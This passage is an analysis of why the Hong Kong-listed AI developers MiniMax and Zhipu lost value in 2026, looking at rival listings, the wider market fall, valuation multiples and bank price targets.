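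*Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) tested this idea on 254 offerings in emerging markets. In the month of a listing, shares that tended to move with the new share fell relative to others. The effect was stronger for large offerings and in markets that were less open to international investors. MiniMax and Zhipu are probably the closest substitutes for Moonshot on the Hong Kong exchange, so the study suggests they would be among the shares hurt most. But Hong Kong is very open to foreign money, which should weaken the effect.

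The other offerings would draw on different investors. DeepSeek's Shanghai listing would compete mainly for mainland money, which helped drive Zhipu's rise in June. Anthropic and OpenAI would appeal more to international funds, since China's capital controls make it hard for most mainland investors to buy American shares. If Anthropic sold a 5% stake at its mid-2026 valuation, it would raise about US$48 billion, more than MiniMax and Zhipu were worth together on 22 October. Most of that money would come from investors who had never owned either Chinese company, but even a small shift of money by international funds could affect stocks of their size.

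Some of MiniMax's and Zhipu's backers have already put money into DeepSeek. Yicai Global lists Tencent, Meituan and Legend Capital, which all hold Zhipu shares, among the investors in DeepSeek's new round, along with the MiniMax investors IDG and Boyu. Tencent's affiliates supplied roughly US$1.5 billion, about 9.6% of the round. That is between three and four times what Tencent's stake in Zhipu was worth on 22 October. There is no evidence that these investors sold MiniMax or Zhipu shares to pay for DeepSeek, and Zhipu's early shareholders couldn't have done so before January. But the investors can now own part of a Chinese model developer without holding shares in MiniMax or Zhipu.

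The new listings would also remove the scarcity premium in MiniMax's and Zhipu's share prices. Early buyers had some reason to think the scarcity would last, because Yang Zhilin said at the end of 2025 that Moonshot was in no hurry to list, according to LatePost.

### What happens to competitors after a large offering

A listing also gives the new company money to compete with. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that listed companies' share prices fell after another company in their industry completed an initial public offering, and rose after one withdrew its offering. The listed companies' operating performance also got worse in the years after a completed offering.

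Companies often withdraw an offering because investors have lost interest in their industry. If an offering affected competitors only by showing how keen investors were, competitors' share prices should fall after a withdrawal. Their prices rose after these withdrawals, which suggests that investors were relieved that a rival would not get the money.

Hsu and colleagues found that three advantages of newly listed companies helped explain which competitors did badly and which survived. A newly listed company has more cash and can rely less on debt, the reputation of the banks that underwrote its listing reassures customers and investors, and it often owns valuable research.

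The study is a good reason to expect some harm, but not a crash. Average share price reactions in studies of this kind are usually a few percent at most. Companies also tend to list when their industry is doing unusually well, so competitors' results might have worsened afterwards anyway. The evidence comes from the United States in earlier decades, where a typical competitor had been listed for years. MiniMax and Zhipu listed only in January and raised another US$6 billion in July, so they already have much of what a listing provides. If Moonshot and DeepSeek listed too, MiniMax and Zhipu would mostly lose an advantage over them rather than fall behind.

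DeepSeek has already gained its financial advantage without listing. At early 2026 spending rates, US$15 billion would pay for MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined research for about 12 years. A cancelled Shanghai offering would therefore help the two companies less than the study suggests. Moonshot has also raised money privately, but cancelling its listing would still deprive it of up to US$5 billion.

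### What rivals' accounts might reveal

A company has to publish detailed accounts before it lists. Investors could then compare Moonshot's growth, gross margin and computing costs with those of MiniMax and Zhipu. The comparison would hurt most if DeepSeek or Moonshot made money at prices that leave the other two with thin margins.

However, MiniMax and Zhipu would look cheap relative to their revenue. The next table compares each company's value with its annualised revenue, using figures collected by LatePost. DeepSeek's revenue figure is based on The Information's report that it took in 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. The values for MiniMax and Zhipu are as of 22 October.

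| Company | Value (US$ billion) | Annualised revenue (US$ million) | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92 | 121 (January to July) | about 760 |
| Moonshot | 50 | 300 (mid-June) | about 170 |
| Zhipu | 27 | 1,600 (August) | 17 |
| MiniMax | 7 | 800 (August) | 9 |

The revenue figures are rough. LatePost says Zhipu and MiniMax haven't explained whether their ARR includes only repeat business or all recent revenue. Zhipu's figure would also mean that its monthly API revenue had risen to at least about four times its second-quarter level, so it needs confirming in the next accounts. Moonshot's figure predates Kimi K3's release, and its president said that ARR from business customers multiplied afterwards. But even if Moonshot's total ARR had grown fivefold to US$1.5 billion, the company would still be valued at 33 times that revenue, almost twice Zhipu's ratio.

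Private investors were therefore paying for something other than current sales, most likely the quality of the rivals' models and the companies' potential earnings. Private valuations can also be too high because private investors often get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to redeem their shares.

### Could the listings help MiniMax and Zhipu?

If investors in Hong Kong are willing to value Moonshot at US$50 billion, some may decide that Zhipu and MiniMax are too cheap. A popular offering would also bring more analysts and funds to the industry. In January 2026, MiniMax's strong debut a day after Zhipu's didn't stop Zhipu's shares from rising.

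Conditions have changed since then, though. By October investors had much more stock to choose from and had lost money on both companies.

A poor reception for Moonshot's listing would be worse for MiniMax and Zhipu than no listing. If Moonshot had an ARR of US$1.5 billion and investors valued it at 17 times ARR, the same ratio as Zhipu, it would be worth about US$26 billion, half its private valuation. Zhipu would then compete with a company that had a better model and a similar price relative to sales.

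The weak market may delay the listings. Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management, expected the sell-off to "put a stop" to many companies' plans to list, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters report from late October. Buyers of newly listed technology shares had done badly. Investors applied for 8,000 times the shares available to them in the robot maker Unitree, but its price halved after trading began in August. DeepSeek might be able to wait easily because it has raised so much money privately. Moonshot has more reason to go ahead, because it needs money for computing power, which ran short in July.

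A delay would postpone the extra supply of shares, but investors would still know it was coming. A delay would also probably mean the market was weak, which is bad for MiniMax and Zhipu too.

### How much of the fall came before the listing news?

Most of the fall came before the first report of Moonshot's application. At midday on 1 September, the day before that report, Zhipu traded at HK$1,230, about 61% of the way down from its highest close to its price on 22 October. MiniMax was already about 86% of the way down by 27 August, when it traded at HK$314.

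Some investors had already been expecting new listings. 张 reported on 18 June that Felix Wang of Hedgeye had warned about them, but the warning had no obvious effect, since Zhipu's shares reached their record price four days later. The mid-July reports about DeepSeek came within days of Kimi K3's release, so it is impossible to separate their effect from the model's.

The listings are a more plausible cause of the decline in September and October, when the reports became more specific. But DeepSeek and OpenAI were also cutting prices at the time, and the Chinese market was falling. MiniMax and Zhipu had also been losing ground to Moonshot's models, which would have hurt them whether or not Moonshot sold shares.

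### MiniMax's and Zhipu's own plans to list in Shanghai

MiniMax and Zhipu also want to sell shares on the STAR Market, the technology board of the Shanghai exchange. This would give them another source of money and let mainland investors buy their shares directly. A company preparing for a mainland listing first works with a bank that checks its records and trains its managers in the rules. China Daily reported that MiniMax signed an agreement to begin this process on 29 May, after Zhipu had started.

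Zhipu has the easier route because it is a mainland company. It can use the STAR Market's fifth listing standard, which lets unprofitable companies list if their expected market value is at least 4 billion yuan. Wallstreetcn reported in mid-June that regulators had extended this standard to model developers. According to 虎嗅, Zhipu had reached the final check of its preparations by 17 June, 11 days after registering for them. This stage usually takes months. On 22 October Zhipu was worth about 184 billion yuan, 46 times the minimum, so its lower share price was no obstacle to qualifying.

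MiniMax faces stricter rules because it is a Cayman Islands company already listed outside mainland China. It has to meet one of two conditions:

- a market value of at least 200 billion yuan
- a market value of at least 20 billion yuan, together with internationally leading technology that it developed itself and an advantage over its competitors

When MiniMax signed its agreement in May, it was worth about 226 billion yuan, enough to meet the first condition. Two weeks later it was worth 106 billion yuan, and by 22 October, 48 billion. With its current number of shares, MiniMax would need a share price of about HK$670, more than four times its October price, to be worth 200 billion yuan again.

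虎嗅 describes a vicious circle in which a lower share price makes a Shanghai listing less likely, which gives investors another reason to sell. This effect is limited, however, because MiniMax can still try to meet the second condition. The 20 billion yuan minimum corresponds to a share price of about HK$67, well below MiniMax's early December low of around HK$111. The harder part is persuading regulators that its technology leads internationally, after several Chinese competitors released stronger models over the summer.

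A lower share price also means that existing shareholders must give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money. Suppose each company wanted to raise 10 billion yuan (about US$1.5 billion) by selling new shares at its Hong Kong price. Zhipu would have had to give new investors about 1% of the company at its highest close in June, but 5% at its price on 22 October. MiniMax would have had to give them 4% at the end of May and 17% in October. The actual percentages might be lower, because mainland shares often trade at higher prices than the same company's Hong Kong shares.

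In June, the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅) argued that Zhipu deserved a higher valuation partly because it would be one of very few AI model developers with shares in both Hong Kong and Shanghai. A Shanghai listing by DeepSeek could weaken that argument, because mainland investors would be able to buy a larger competitor on the same exchange.

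## How much of the fall belonged to the whole market?

Most Chinese technology shares fell between the summer and October, so MiniMax and Zhipu would probably have lost value even without bad news of their own. The STAR 50, an index of 50 large companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, lost 40% in less than four months. That erased about US$480 billion of market value, according to AsiaOne. The CSI 300, which covers the 300 biggest companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, dropped about 20% from its June high.

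*China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) gives the loss on all mainland shares since May, which was 16 times the US$150 billion that MiniMax and Zhipu lost. The mainland figure doesn't include either company because their shares trade only in Hong Kong.

### Why Chinese shares fell

The STAR 50 rose about 75% between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). At its 30 June peak, it traded at more than 80 times analysts' earnings forecasts. A 75% rise followed by a 40% fall leaves an index only 5% above where it started, so the crash mostly undid a recent boom.

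The CSI 300 fell more slowly, from 5,059 points in June to 4,036 by 22 October, according to *What’s going on in China?* (2026). China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) reported that the index had fallen for ten weeks in a row by 20 October. The economy was still growing at 4.5% a year.

AsiaOne reported that there was no obvious trigger. Traders blamed high share prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. China Economic Review also cited weak demand at home and a worldwide retreat from AI investments. Foreign investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan (US$13.5 billion) through the Hong Kong trading link in the third quarter, more than half of what they had put in between April and June.

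Some of these causes apply poorly to MiniMax and Zhipu. A ban on Chinese equipment would hurt companies that make chips and optical parts much more than companies that sell tokens. Rising interest rates apply better, because they reduce the present value of distant profits. Yields on ten-year US government bonds were near 5% in October. But raising the return investors require from 12% to 13% a year makes profits ten years away worth 8.5% less today, which is small compared with a fall of 81%.

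### What has happened since October

The Hang Seng Tech Index closed at 3,793.93 on 22 October, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒生科技指数跌5%* (2026). It rose 2% the next day, then fell again. By 20 November it was at 3,511, 7.5% below its 22 October close and close to half its October 2025 peak of 6,715, 第一财经 reported.

The mainland market turned sharply upward on 27 November, when China's cabinet called for a bigger role for the "national team", the state-backed institutions that buy shares to steady the market. The Shanghai Composite rose 3.7% that day and the STAR Composite 14.2%, according to Yicai Global's *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures* (2026). Liu (2026) noted in *China’s State Council meeting calls for greater role by ‘national team’* that this was the cabinet's second statement on the stock market in a month. The market lost some of the gain on 4 December, when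 the Shanghai Composite fell 1.2% and ChiNext, an index of growth companies in Shenzhen, fell 4.5%, according to 배 (2026), in *[중국증시 마감] 기술주 팔고 방어주로…촹예반 4.48% 급락, 백주∙은행株만 선방*.

MiniMax didn't follow this pattern. It reached its low on 2 December and then gained about 40% in two days while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2%. 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%* (2026) linked the second day's gain to the M4 model. Buying by index funds may also have contributed, since MiniMax and Zhipu were both about to join the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, according to 新华财经's *12月7日起恒生科技指数迎大调整* (2026). But Zhipu rose only about 5% over those two days, so index buying probably explains only a small part of MiniMax's gain.

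### How the two shares compare with other AI companies

The table shows the falls in MiniMax and Zhipu shares from 2 July, to match the period of the chipmakers' falls as closely as possible. The periods still differ by days or weeks.

| Index or company | Business | Period (2026) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | Large mainland companies | June high to 22 October | 20% |
| CXMT | Memory chips | High after listing to mid-October | 27% |
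| ChiNext | Shenzhen growth companies | July to mid-October | 36% |
| STAR 50 | Shanghai technology companies | 30 June to late October | 40% |
| MetaX and Moore Threads | AI chips | July to late October | About 50% |
| MiniMax | AI models | 2 July to 22 October | 55% |
| Innolight and Eoptolink | Optical parts | June and July highs to late October | About 60% |
| Zhipu | AI models | 2 July to 22 October | 74% |

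From early July, MiniMax fell only slightly further than the two AI chipmakers, even though the chipmakers faced neither a token price war nor a large lock-up expiry that month. But MiniMax had already lost most of its value by then, so this comparison covers less than a quarter of its fall from its highest close. Zhipu fell much further than any of the others over the same period.

The Hang Seng Tech Index is a natural comparison because both companies belong to it, but it began falling in October 2025, long before the mainland indices did. By 22 October 2026 it was 44% below its peak. It had fallen less than that since June, because it was already down by early June, as 经济参考报's *智谱、Minimax双双纳入恒生科技指数* (2026) reported. MiniMax had probably done better than the index since its January offering, even after closing below its offer price.

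The index also reflects some of MiniMax's and Zhipu's own losses, because both companies joined it in June. Banks estimated that they would together make up 5% to 9% of the index when they joined. At that weight, a fall of about 80% in both shares would lower the index by 4% to 7% even if all other members' share prices stayed the same. The CSI 300 contains neither company, so it is a better benchmark for the estimate below.

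### A rough estimate of the market's part

Some shares react more strongly to the market than others. Investors call this sensitivity beta. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 20% when the market falls 10%. Multiplying the market's fall by a share's beta gives the fall that the market alone would have caused.

The STAR 50 fell twice as far as the CSI 300, so it is reasonable to assume that a Chinese technology share falls 2% for every 1% fall in the CSI 300. On that assumption, the CSI 300's 20% drop would have lowered Zhipu's price by 40%, from about HK$2,425 on 22 June to HK$1,455. By 22 October the price was HK$460.80, 68% below the level that the market's fall would explain. MiniMax would have fallen from HK$616.50 to about HK$370 but ended at HK$160.70, which is 57% lower.

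The market's share of each loss depends on which cause is assumed to come first. If the market's 40% fall came first, it took HK$970 off Zhipu's share price, or 49% of the total loss. If the company's own troubles came first, they cut the price to HK$768, and the market's fall then took off only HK$307, or 16%. Because the two happened together, the next table compares the logarithms of the price changes, which avoids choosing an order and puts the market's share of Zhipu's loss at 31%.

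| Sensitivity | Fall due to the market | Zhipu's further fall | MiniMax's further fall | Market's share of Zhipu's fall | Market's share of MiniMax's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 76% | 67% | 13% | 17% |
| 2 | 40% | 68% | 57% | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 60% | 52% | 35% | 55% | 68% |

With a sensitivity of 3, the market alone could have made both shares fall as far as Innolight and Eoptolink did. That sensitivity is probably too high, because part of the drop in those two companies' shares came from American plans to keep their products out of data centres.

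More than half of MiniMax's fall from its highest close, measured in Hong Kong dollars, came before 22 June. The mainland market was rising for most of that time, so it can't explain that earlier loss. Weakness in Hong Kong technology shares may have contributed.

If the market caused none of MiniMax's loss before 22 June, then at a sensitivity of 2 it accounts for about US$41 billion of the two companies' combined loss, or a little over a quarter. At a sensitivity of 3, it accounts for about US$73 billion, or just under half.

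### What could make the estimate wrong

The estimate depends as much on the starting date as on the sensitivity, because it starts at the top of Zhipu's June jump. If the fall is measured from 12 June instead, with the same 20% market fall and a sensitivity of 2, the proportion explained by the market rises to 59% for Zhipu and 57% for MiniMax. So if the June jump was a brief mania, the market accounts for more of the rest of the fall.

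The sensitivity of 2 is an assumption based on other technology shares. A better estimate would compare each share's daily changes with the market's over many months. But the two companies had been listed for less than ten months, and the July lock-up expiries could have changed how their prices responded to the market.

It is also hard to separate the market from AI. AI companies made up 42% of the market value of Chinese shares and 57% of trading, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by AsiaOne. If investors decided that AI would earn less than they had hoped, the CSI 300 would fall, and the estimate would count the related fall in Zhipu's shares as a market effect. The part of the fall attributed to the market therefore includes some of the effect of worries about Zhipu's own industry.

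State buying works in the other direction, because the national team supports mainland shares and the CSI 300 probably fell less than it would have without that help. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed only in Hong Kong and got little direct benefit, so the part of their fall that exceeds the CSI 300's may include some market weakness that state buying hid in the index.

### Which large falls came with the market?

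As a check, the next table lists some of the two shares' large single-day falls. The figures come mainly from daily market reports by 每日经济新闻 and 金融界. The last column subtracts twice the Hang Seng Tech Index's move from Zhipu's. An asterisk marks a change during the morning.

| Date (2026) | Hang Seng Tech Index | Zhipu | MiniMax | Zhipu without the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | +0.8% | −9% | −9% | −10% |
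| 9 June | Up | −13% | – | – |
| 17 July | Down | −28% | −16% | – |
| 20 July | +2.8% | −20% | – | −24% |
| 15 October | −2.7% | −10% | −12% | −5% |
| 22 October | −5.0% | −7% | −6%* | +3% |
| 2 December* | −2% | −10% | −3% | −6% |

The clearest evidence against a market explanation comes from 20 July, the second trading day after Kimi K3's release, when Zhipu fell 20% while the market rose. State support may have caused part of the market's rise. Two state-owned companies put about 60 billion yuan into supporting mainland shares, according to Chi and Ma (2026), in *China’s ‘national team’ injects 60 billion yuan to support A-shares*. But even if the index had been flat, almost all of Zhipu's fall would have had a cause other than the market.

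The falls of 24 April and 9 June also went against the market. 每日经济新闻 reported that the chipmaker Hua Hong rose more than 15% on 24 April and that the AI chip company Iluvatar gained over 11% on 9 June. It also reported that MiniMax dropped more than 7% on 11 September while Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi all rose. MiniMax and Zhipu both fell sharply again on 14 September. In a related headline, 第一财经's *恒生科技指数跌超2%* (2026) links those falls to new fundraising and signs of a slowdown at large foreign companies.

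On 17 July the market and the companies' own news both pushed prices down. Haitong International, a broker cited by 财联社, blamed the market's weakness in July on worries about US interest rates, investors in South Korea cutting their borrowing, and lock-up expiries in Hong Kong. That weakness probably deepened Zhipu's fall on the 17th, but the further drop on the 20th suggests K3 mattered more.

By October the two shares were falling along with chipmakers' shares. On the 15th, Iluvatar lost more than 13%, Biren more than 11% and Hua Hong nearly 8%, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指跌1.03%、科指跌2.72%* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax fell by similar amounts, which suggests investors were selling AI shares in general.

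The market can also account for MiniMax's close below its offer price on 22 October, although a long decline had already brought the shares near that price. That morning the Hang Seng Tech Index reached its lowest level since September 2024, after Chinese shares listed in New York had fallen overnight (金融界, *恒生科技跌穿3900点创2024年9月以来新低*, 2026). Zhipu fell less that day than expected from a sensitivity of 2. The next day MiniMax rose by about 17% to HK$187.60, back above its offer price (曾, *港股终迎反弹 恒生科技指数涨超2% MiniMax涨超16%*, 2026).

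Figures from China Economic Review imply that the CSI 300 was still at about 4,540 on 21 September, so roughly half of its fall from June came in the month before 22 October. Most of Zhipu's loss came before September. The market therefore explains the autumn decline better than it explains the July crash.

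## Were the shares cheap after the fall?

Measured by price-to-sales ratio, MiniMax was cheaper than Anthropic after the fall, and Zhipu was much more expensive. 王戴明 divided each company's market value on 22 October by its revenue for the twelve months to June 2026, which gave ratios of about 44 for MiniMax and 129 for Zhipu. His ratio for Anthropic, about 76, is a pre-listing estimate based on the US$1.5 trillion valuation that some investors expected at its listing. Anthropic has since listed, and a headline published alongside 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026) reports a record close at the start of December.

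Whether the shares were cheap depends heavily on the revenue figure. In the table, 王戴明 calculated the ratios for the twelve months to June, except the one for December. The others use the companies' reported revenue, their ARR claims and JPMorgan's forecasts.

| Revenue used | Zhipu, June high | Zhipu, 22 October | MiniMax, March high | MiniMax, 22 October | MiniMax, 7 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
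| Full year 2025 | 1,570 | 254 | 673 | 91 | 100 |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | 749 | 129 | 317 | 44 | 48 |
| Latest ARR at the time | 680 | 17 | 355 | 9 | 8 |
| JPMorgan's June forecast for 2027 | 121 | 20 | – | 13 | 14 |

People who bought at the highs couldn't have known the revenue for the whole period to June, so the 2025 figures are closer to the information they had. Lee had already calculated a ratio of more than 1,000 for Zhipu at its 29 May high.

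Both shares look far cheaper relative to ARR than to the past year's revenue because sales were growing so fast. Zhipu's claimed ARR for August was seven times its revenue for the twelve months to June. At their mid-2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about 18 times their combined ARR. Zhipu traded at roughly the same multiple in October, and MiniMax at half that. But Zhipu's and MiniMax's ARR claims are only rough guides to a year's revenue.

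The multiples behind JPMorgan's June targets, which Wallstreetcn reported, imply forecasts of about US$1.4 billion for Zhipu's 2027 sales and US$550 million for MiniMax's. Both companies' claimed ARR in August was already higher than these forecasts, so their shares look more expensive on forecast sales than on ARR, whereas a growing company normally looks cheaper on forecast revenue than on current revenue.

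Price-to-sales ratios also don't account for gross margin, the share of sales a company keeps after direct costs. Gross margins were 65% for Anthropic, 26.4% for Zhipu and 17.9% for MiniMax, so 王戴明's ratios are equivalent to about 117, 490 and 245 times gross profit. MiniMax was cheaper than Anthropic relative to sales but about twice as expensive relative to gross profit.

The best case for calling MiniMax cheap is its lowest close, which was HK$87.40 on 25 November, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*. By 2 December the shares were at about HK$111. At the November low, the whole company was worth about US$3.9 billion. Subtracting its cash, adding back the convertible bonds and allowing for spending since July gives a value of roughly US$1.8 billion for the business itself, less than twice its ARR.

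### How much revenue would justify the October prices?

A share is worth buying if the company's future profits give the buyer a good enough return. The revenue this requires in five years is:

V × (1 + r)⁵ ÷ (m × P)

V is the market value today, r is the annual return the investor wants, m is the net margin (the share of revenue left as profit after all costs and tax), and P is the price-to-earnings ratio (market value divided by annual profit).

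MiniMax was worth US$7.2 billion on 22 October. An investor who wants 12% a year needs it to be worth US$12.6 billion five years later. If the shares then trade at 25 times earnings, MiniMax must earn about US$500 million a year. At a net margin of 20%, that requires annual revenue of US$2.5 billion.

Zhipu was worth US$27.4 billion, so on the same assumptions it would need to be worth US$48.3 billion, with a profit of US$1.9 billion and revenue of US$9.7 billion. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

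| Assumption changed | Revenue MiniMax needs | Revenue Zhipu needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | US$2.5 billion | US$9.7 billion |
| Net margin of 10% | US$5.0 billion | US$19.3 billion |
| Net margin of 30% | US$1.7 billion | US$6.4 billion |
| 15 times earnings | US$4.2 billion | US$16.1 billion |
| 30 times earnings | US$2.1 billion | US$8.0 billion |
| Required return of 8% | US$2.1 billion | US$8.0 billion |
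| Required return of 20% | US$3.6 billion | US$13.6 billion |
| 25% more shares | US$3.2 billion | US$12.1 billion |

The last row matters because both companies will probably sell more shares before they make a profit. MiniMax's July placing alone increased its share count by 11%.

MiniMax's revenue would have to grow by 26% a year from the ARR claimed for August to reach US$2.5 billion, and Zhipu's by 43% a year to reach US$9.7 billion. Neither rate looks difficult for companies whose revenue had roughly quadrupled or quintupled in a year. The required rates are 73% and 113% if the starting point is revenue for the twelve months to June, and few companies sustain such growth for five years.

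The net margin is harder to justify than the growth. MiniMax can't keep 20% of its revenue as profit while its gross margin is 17.9%. If both companies raised their gross margins to 60% and paid 15% tax, MiniMax could spend about US$920 million a year on research, sales and administration and still reach a 20% net margin. It was already spending US$594 million a year on research alone. Zhipu would have US$3.5 billion for the same costs, over five times its current research spending, because it would need to be a much larger business to support its higher share price.

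Companies with thin margins also tend to have low valuations, since investors rarely pay much for profits that competitors can take away. Assuming a 10% net margin and a valuation of 15 times earnings, neither share was cheap in October, because MiniMax would need revenue of US$8.4 billion and Zhipu US$32 billion to justify their market values.

Even under the original assumptions, Zhipu would have needed revenue of US$49 billion in five years to justify its highest close in June. That is more than four times the combined ARR of the seven leading Chinese developers in Rhodium's comparison.

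### The case for buying

JPMorgan's case for Zhipu in early July relied on the company's open-weight models. When a strong model is free to download, cloud companies run it on their own chips and introduce it to more users, some of whom later pay the developer. Wallstreetcn reported that JPMorgan expected the official API to remain better than copies elsewhere, because the developer keeps improving it after publishing the weights.

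The bank's main example was DeepSeek V4 Pro. The bank estimated that a month's typical work cost US$24 to US$41 through DeepSeek and US$85 to US$196 through some other hosts. This is good evidence that customers can have a reason to use the official service. It is weaker evidence for Zhipu, which was charging high prices, because DeepSeek's advantage was its low price.

According to JRJ, JPMorgan thought investors had largely priced in Zhipu's guidance of US$1 billion in ARR by the end of the year, but not this extra "option value". However, a competitor with a stronger open-weight model could reach the same customers through the same clouds, and Kimi K3 arrived about ten days later.

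More banks recommended buying MiniMax. Goldman Sachs calculated that M3's new design made it more than twice as efficient to run, enough to offset the cost of a model twice as large, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛：维持MiniMax买入，目标价860港元*. The bank also saw DeepSeek's plan to charge more at peak hours as an early sign that the price war was easing. DeepSeek raised its prices in August but cut them again in September.

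每日经济新闻 reported that Goldman expected MiniMax's gross margin to be well above its competitors'. MiniMax's half-year accounts showed a lower margin than Zhipu's, although its newer model, M3, had been on sale for only a month of that period. Bank of America estimated that the margin on running the previous model, M2.7, was more than 40% by the end, and liked MiniMax's shift towards business customers. Citi expected a new video model, H3, to improve investors' mood. Developers downloaded H3 more than 200 million times in four months, 伊 reported, but the shares fell to record lows in that time.

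By December the case for buying was stronger. UBS thought M4 had put MiniMax back among the leading Chinese developers in programming and complex agent tasks, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银：维持MiniMax“买入”评级 目标价500港元* (2026). MiniMax charges foreign customers US$0.80 per million input tokens and US$3.10 per million output tokens for M4, about 2.6 times M3's price. If customers accept the increase, MiniMax will have shown the pricing power that JPMorgan said in June it thought the company lacked.

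M4 may also be cheap to run for its size. 证券时报 cites SemiAnalysis tests in which M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip produced about three times as many tokens as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300, at the same speed for each user. The tests compared different models as well as different chips, so they don't show how much profit MiniMax makes on each token.

### The case for selling

Felix Wang of Hedgeye warned in June about new listings and cheap competition from DeepSeek, though 张 reports no target price for Zhipu. Token prices then fell, and the planned listings became more definite. But anyone who sold Zhipu short on 18 June, at about HK$1,870, would have had a paper loss of about 60% within two trading days, when the shares reached HK$2,980. By October they had fallen to a quarter of the June price.

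Leonid Mironov of Gavekal had favoured Zhipu in June, but by October he had doubts about both companies. He thought they still needed to find a way to win in the long run, 商业周刊 reported. Such uncertainty is a reason to demand a higher return. In the example above, raising the required return from 12% to 20% increases the revenue each company needs by 41%.

Jefferies, which rated Zhipu "hold", made the most detailed sceptical case in early September. Zhipu had raised its guidance for ARR at the end of 2026 to US$2.4 billion, above expectations, but the bank doubted that such growth would last. According to 信報財經新聞's *傑富瑞削智譜目標價 可持續性存疑* (2026), the bank pointed to an unusually strong August, uneven growth in computing supply, and a small number of customers who could switch easily. It also expected Zhipu's cloud margin to fall in the second half as new Chinese chips came into use. Jefferies preferred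 Alibaba and ByteDance, which have their own computing and data, and ways to make money from both.

### How did the price targets turn out?

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share should cost at a later date, usually within a year. JPMorgan's July target for Zhipu was for December 2026. The table compares the main targets with the closing prices on 22 October. Several of the prices at the time are approximate.

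| Date | Bank and rating | Company | Target (HK$) | Price at the time (HK$) | 22 October price compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | JPMorgan, overweight | Zhipu | 1,400 | 1,097 | −67% |
| 22 June | JPMorgan, overweight | Zhipu | 1,800 | 2,425 | −74% |
| Early July | JPMorgan, overweight | Zhipu | 2,000 | 1,610 | −77% |
| Early September | JPMorgan, overweight | Zhipu | 2,000 | 1,230 | −77% |
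| Early September | Jefferies, hold | Zhipu | 1,184 | – | −61% |
| 12 June | JPMorgan, neutral | MiniMax | 400 | 396 | −60% |
| Early July | Goldman Sachs, buy | MiniMax | 860 | 350 | −81% |
| Early July | Citi, buy | MiniMax | 533 | 350 | −70% |
| Early July | Bank of America, buy | MiniMax | 500 | 350 | −68% |
| Early July | JPMorgan, neutral | MiniMax | 300 | 350 | −46% |
| Mid-August | JPMorgan, neutral | MiniMax | 260 | 333 | −38% |

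When JPMorgan set its HK$2,000 target for Zhipu, the shares had to rise by about a quarter in less than six months to reach it. Within two weeks they had fallen to HK$1,107, and from the October price they would have had to more than quadruple by December. Targets dated December had not yet expired on 22 October, but by then every target in the table was far above the market price, even those from banks that didn't recommend buying.

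JPMorgan set the most accurate price target for MiniMax. At some point between early July and mid-August, its target was HK$160, almost exactly the October close, but it then raised the target to HK$260. Its preference for Zhipu had not paid off by October, based on the pair trade's results.

### What do the revisions show?

JPMorgan raised its Zhipu target from HK$950 to HK$2,000 in less than four weeks. The bank cut the target to HK$1,600 by mid-August, then raised it to HK$1,800 and back to HK$2,000. Its MiniMax target went from HK$1,100 to HK$400, HK$300 and HK$160, then up to HK$260. These changes mostly followed large moves in the shares. That doesn't prove the bank copied the market, since the same news about models and prices affected both.

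The method also made large revisions likely. 中金在线's *小摩：重申智谱(02513)“增持”评级 目标价上调至1800港元* (2026) reports that JPMorgan got its HK$1,800 target by valuing Zhipu at 30 times its forecast 2030 profit and discounting the result to the present. At a 12% discount rate over four years, this implies a 2030 profit of about US$5.4 billion, 50 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. When a target depends on profits that far away, a new model can easily justify changing it by hundreds of Hong Kong dollars.

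In early September, JPMorgan raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue by 14% for 2026 and 18% for 2027, and its target price by 11%, according to 东方财富网's *小摩：智谱上半年API业务增长凌厉 升目标价至2,000港元* (2026). Jefferies raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2029 by between 37% and 119% and expected smaller losses, but lowered its target price by 9%, from HK$1,299.80 to HK$1,183.79.

Jefferies had cut the multiple for Zhipu's cloud business from 50 to 30 times forecast ARR, to bring it closer to those of foreign competitors. At 30 times, US$2.4 billion of ARR is worth US$72 billion, nearly all of the value implied by Jefferies' target. With the old multiple, the target would have been about HK$1,970, almost the same as JPMorgan's. The two banks disagreed much less about Zhipu's sales than about how to value them.

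Analysts' overly high revenue forecasts therefore don't fully explain the fall. Zhipu more than doubled its guidance for year-end ARR between July and September, yet its shares lost 63% over the next seven weeks. By 22 October, investors were paying 11 times the guided ARR rather than 30 or 50.

Bank of America and UBS still had targets of HK$400 and HK$500 for MiniMax on 8 December. MiniMax's managers told Bank of America that ARR had passed US$1 billion by the end of October and should grow several-fold by the end of 2027, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜美银：重申MiniMax“买入”评级及目标价400港元* (2026). If investors keep paying about eight times ARR and MiniMax issues no more shares, it would need ARR of US$2.3 billion for its shares to reach HK$400 and US$2.9 billion for them to reach HK$500. Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt that the multiple will hold, because its shares were about a third cheaper by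 October than at the end of March, even though its ARR rose more than sixfold between March and August.
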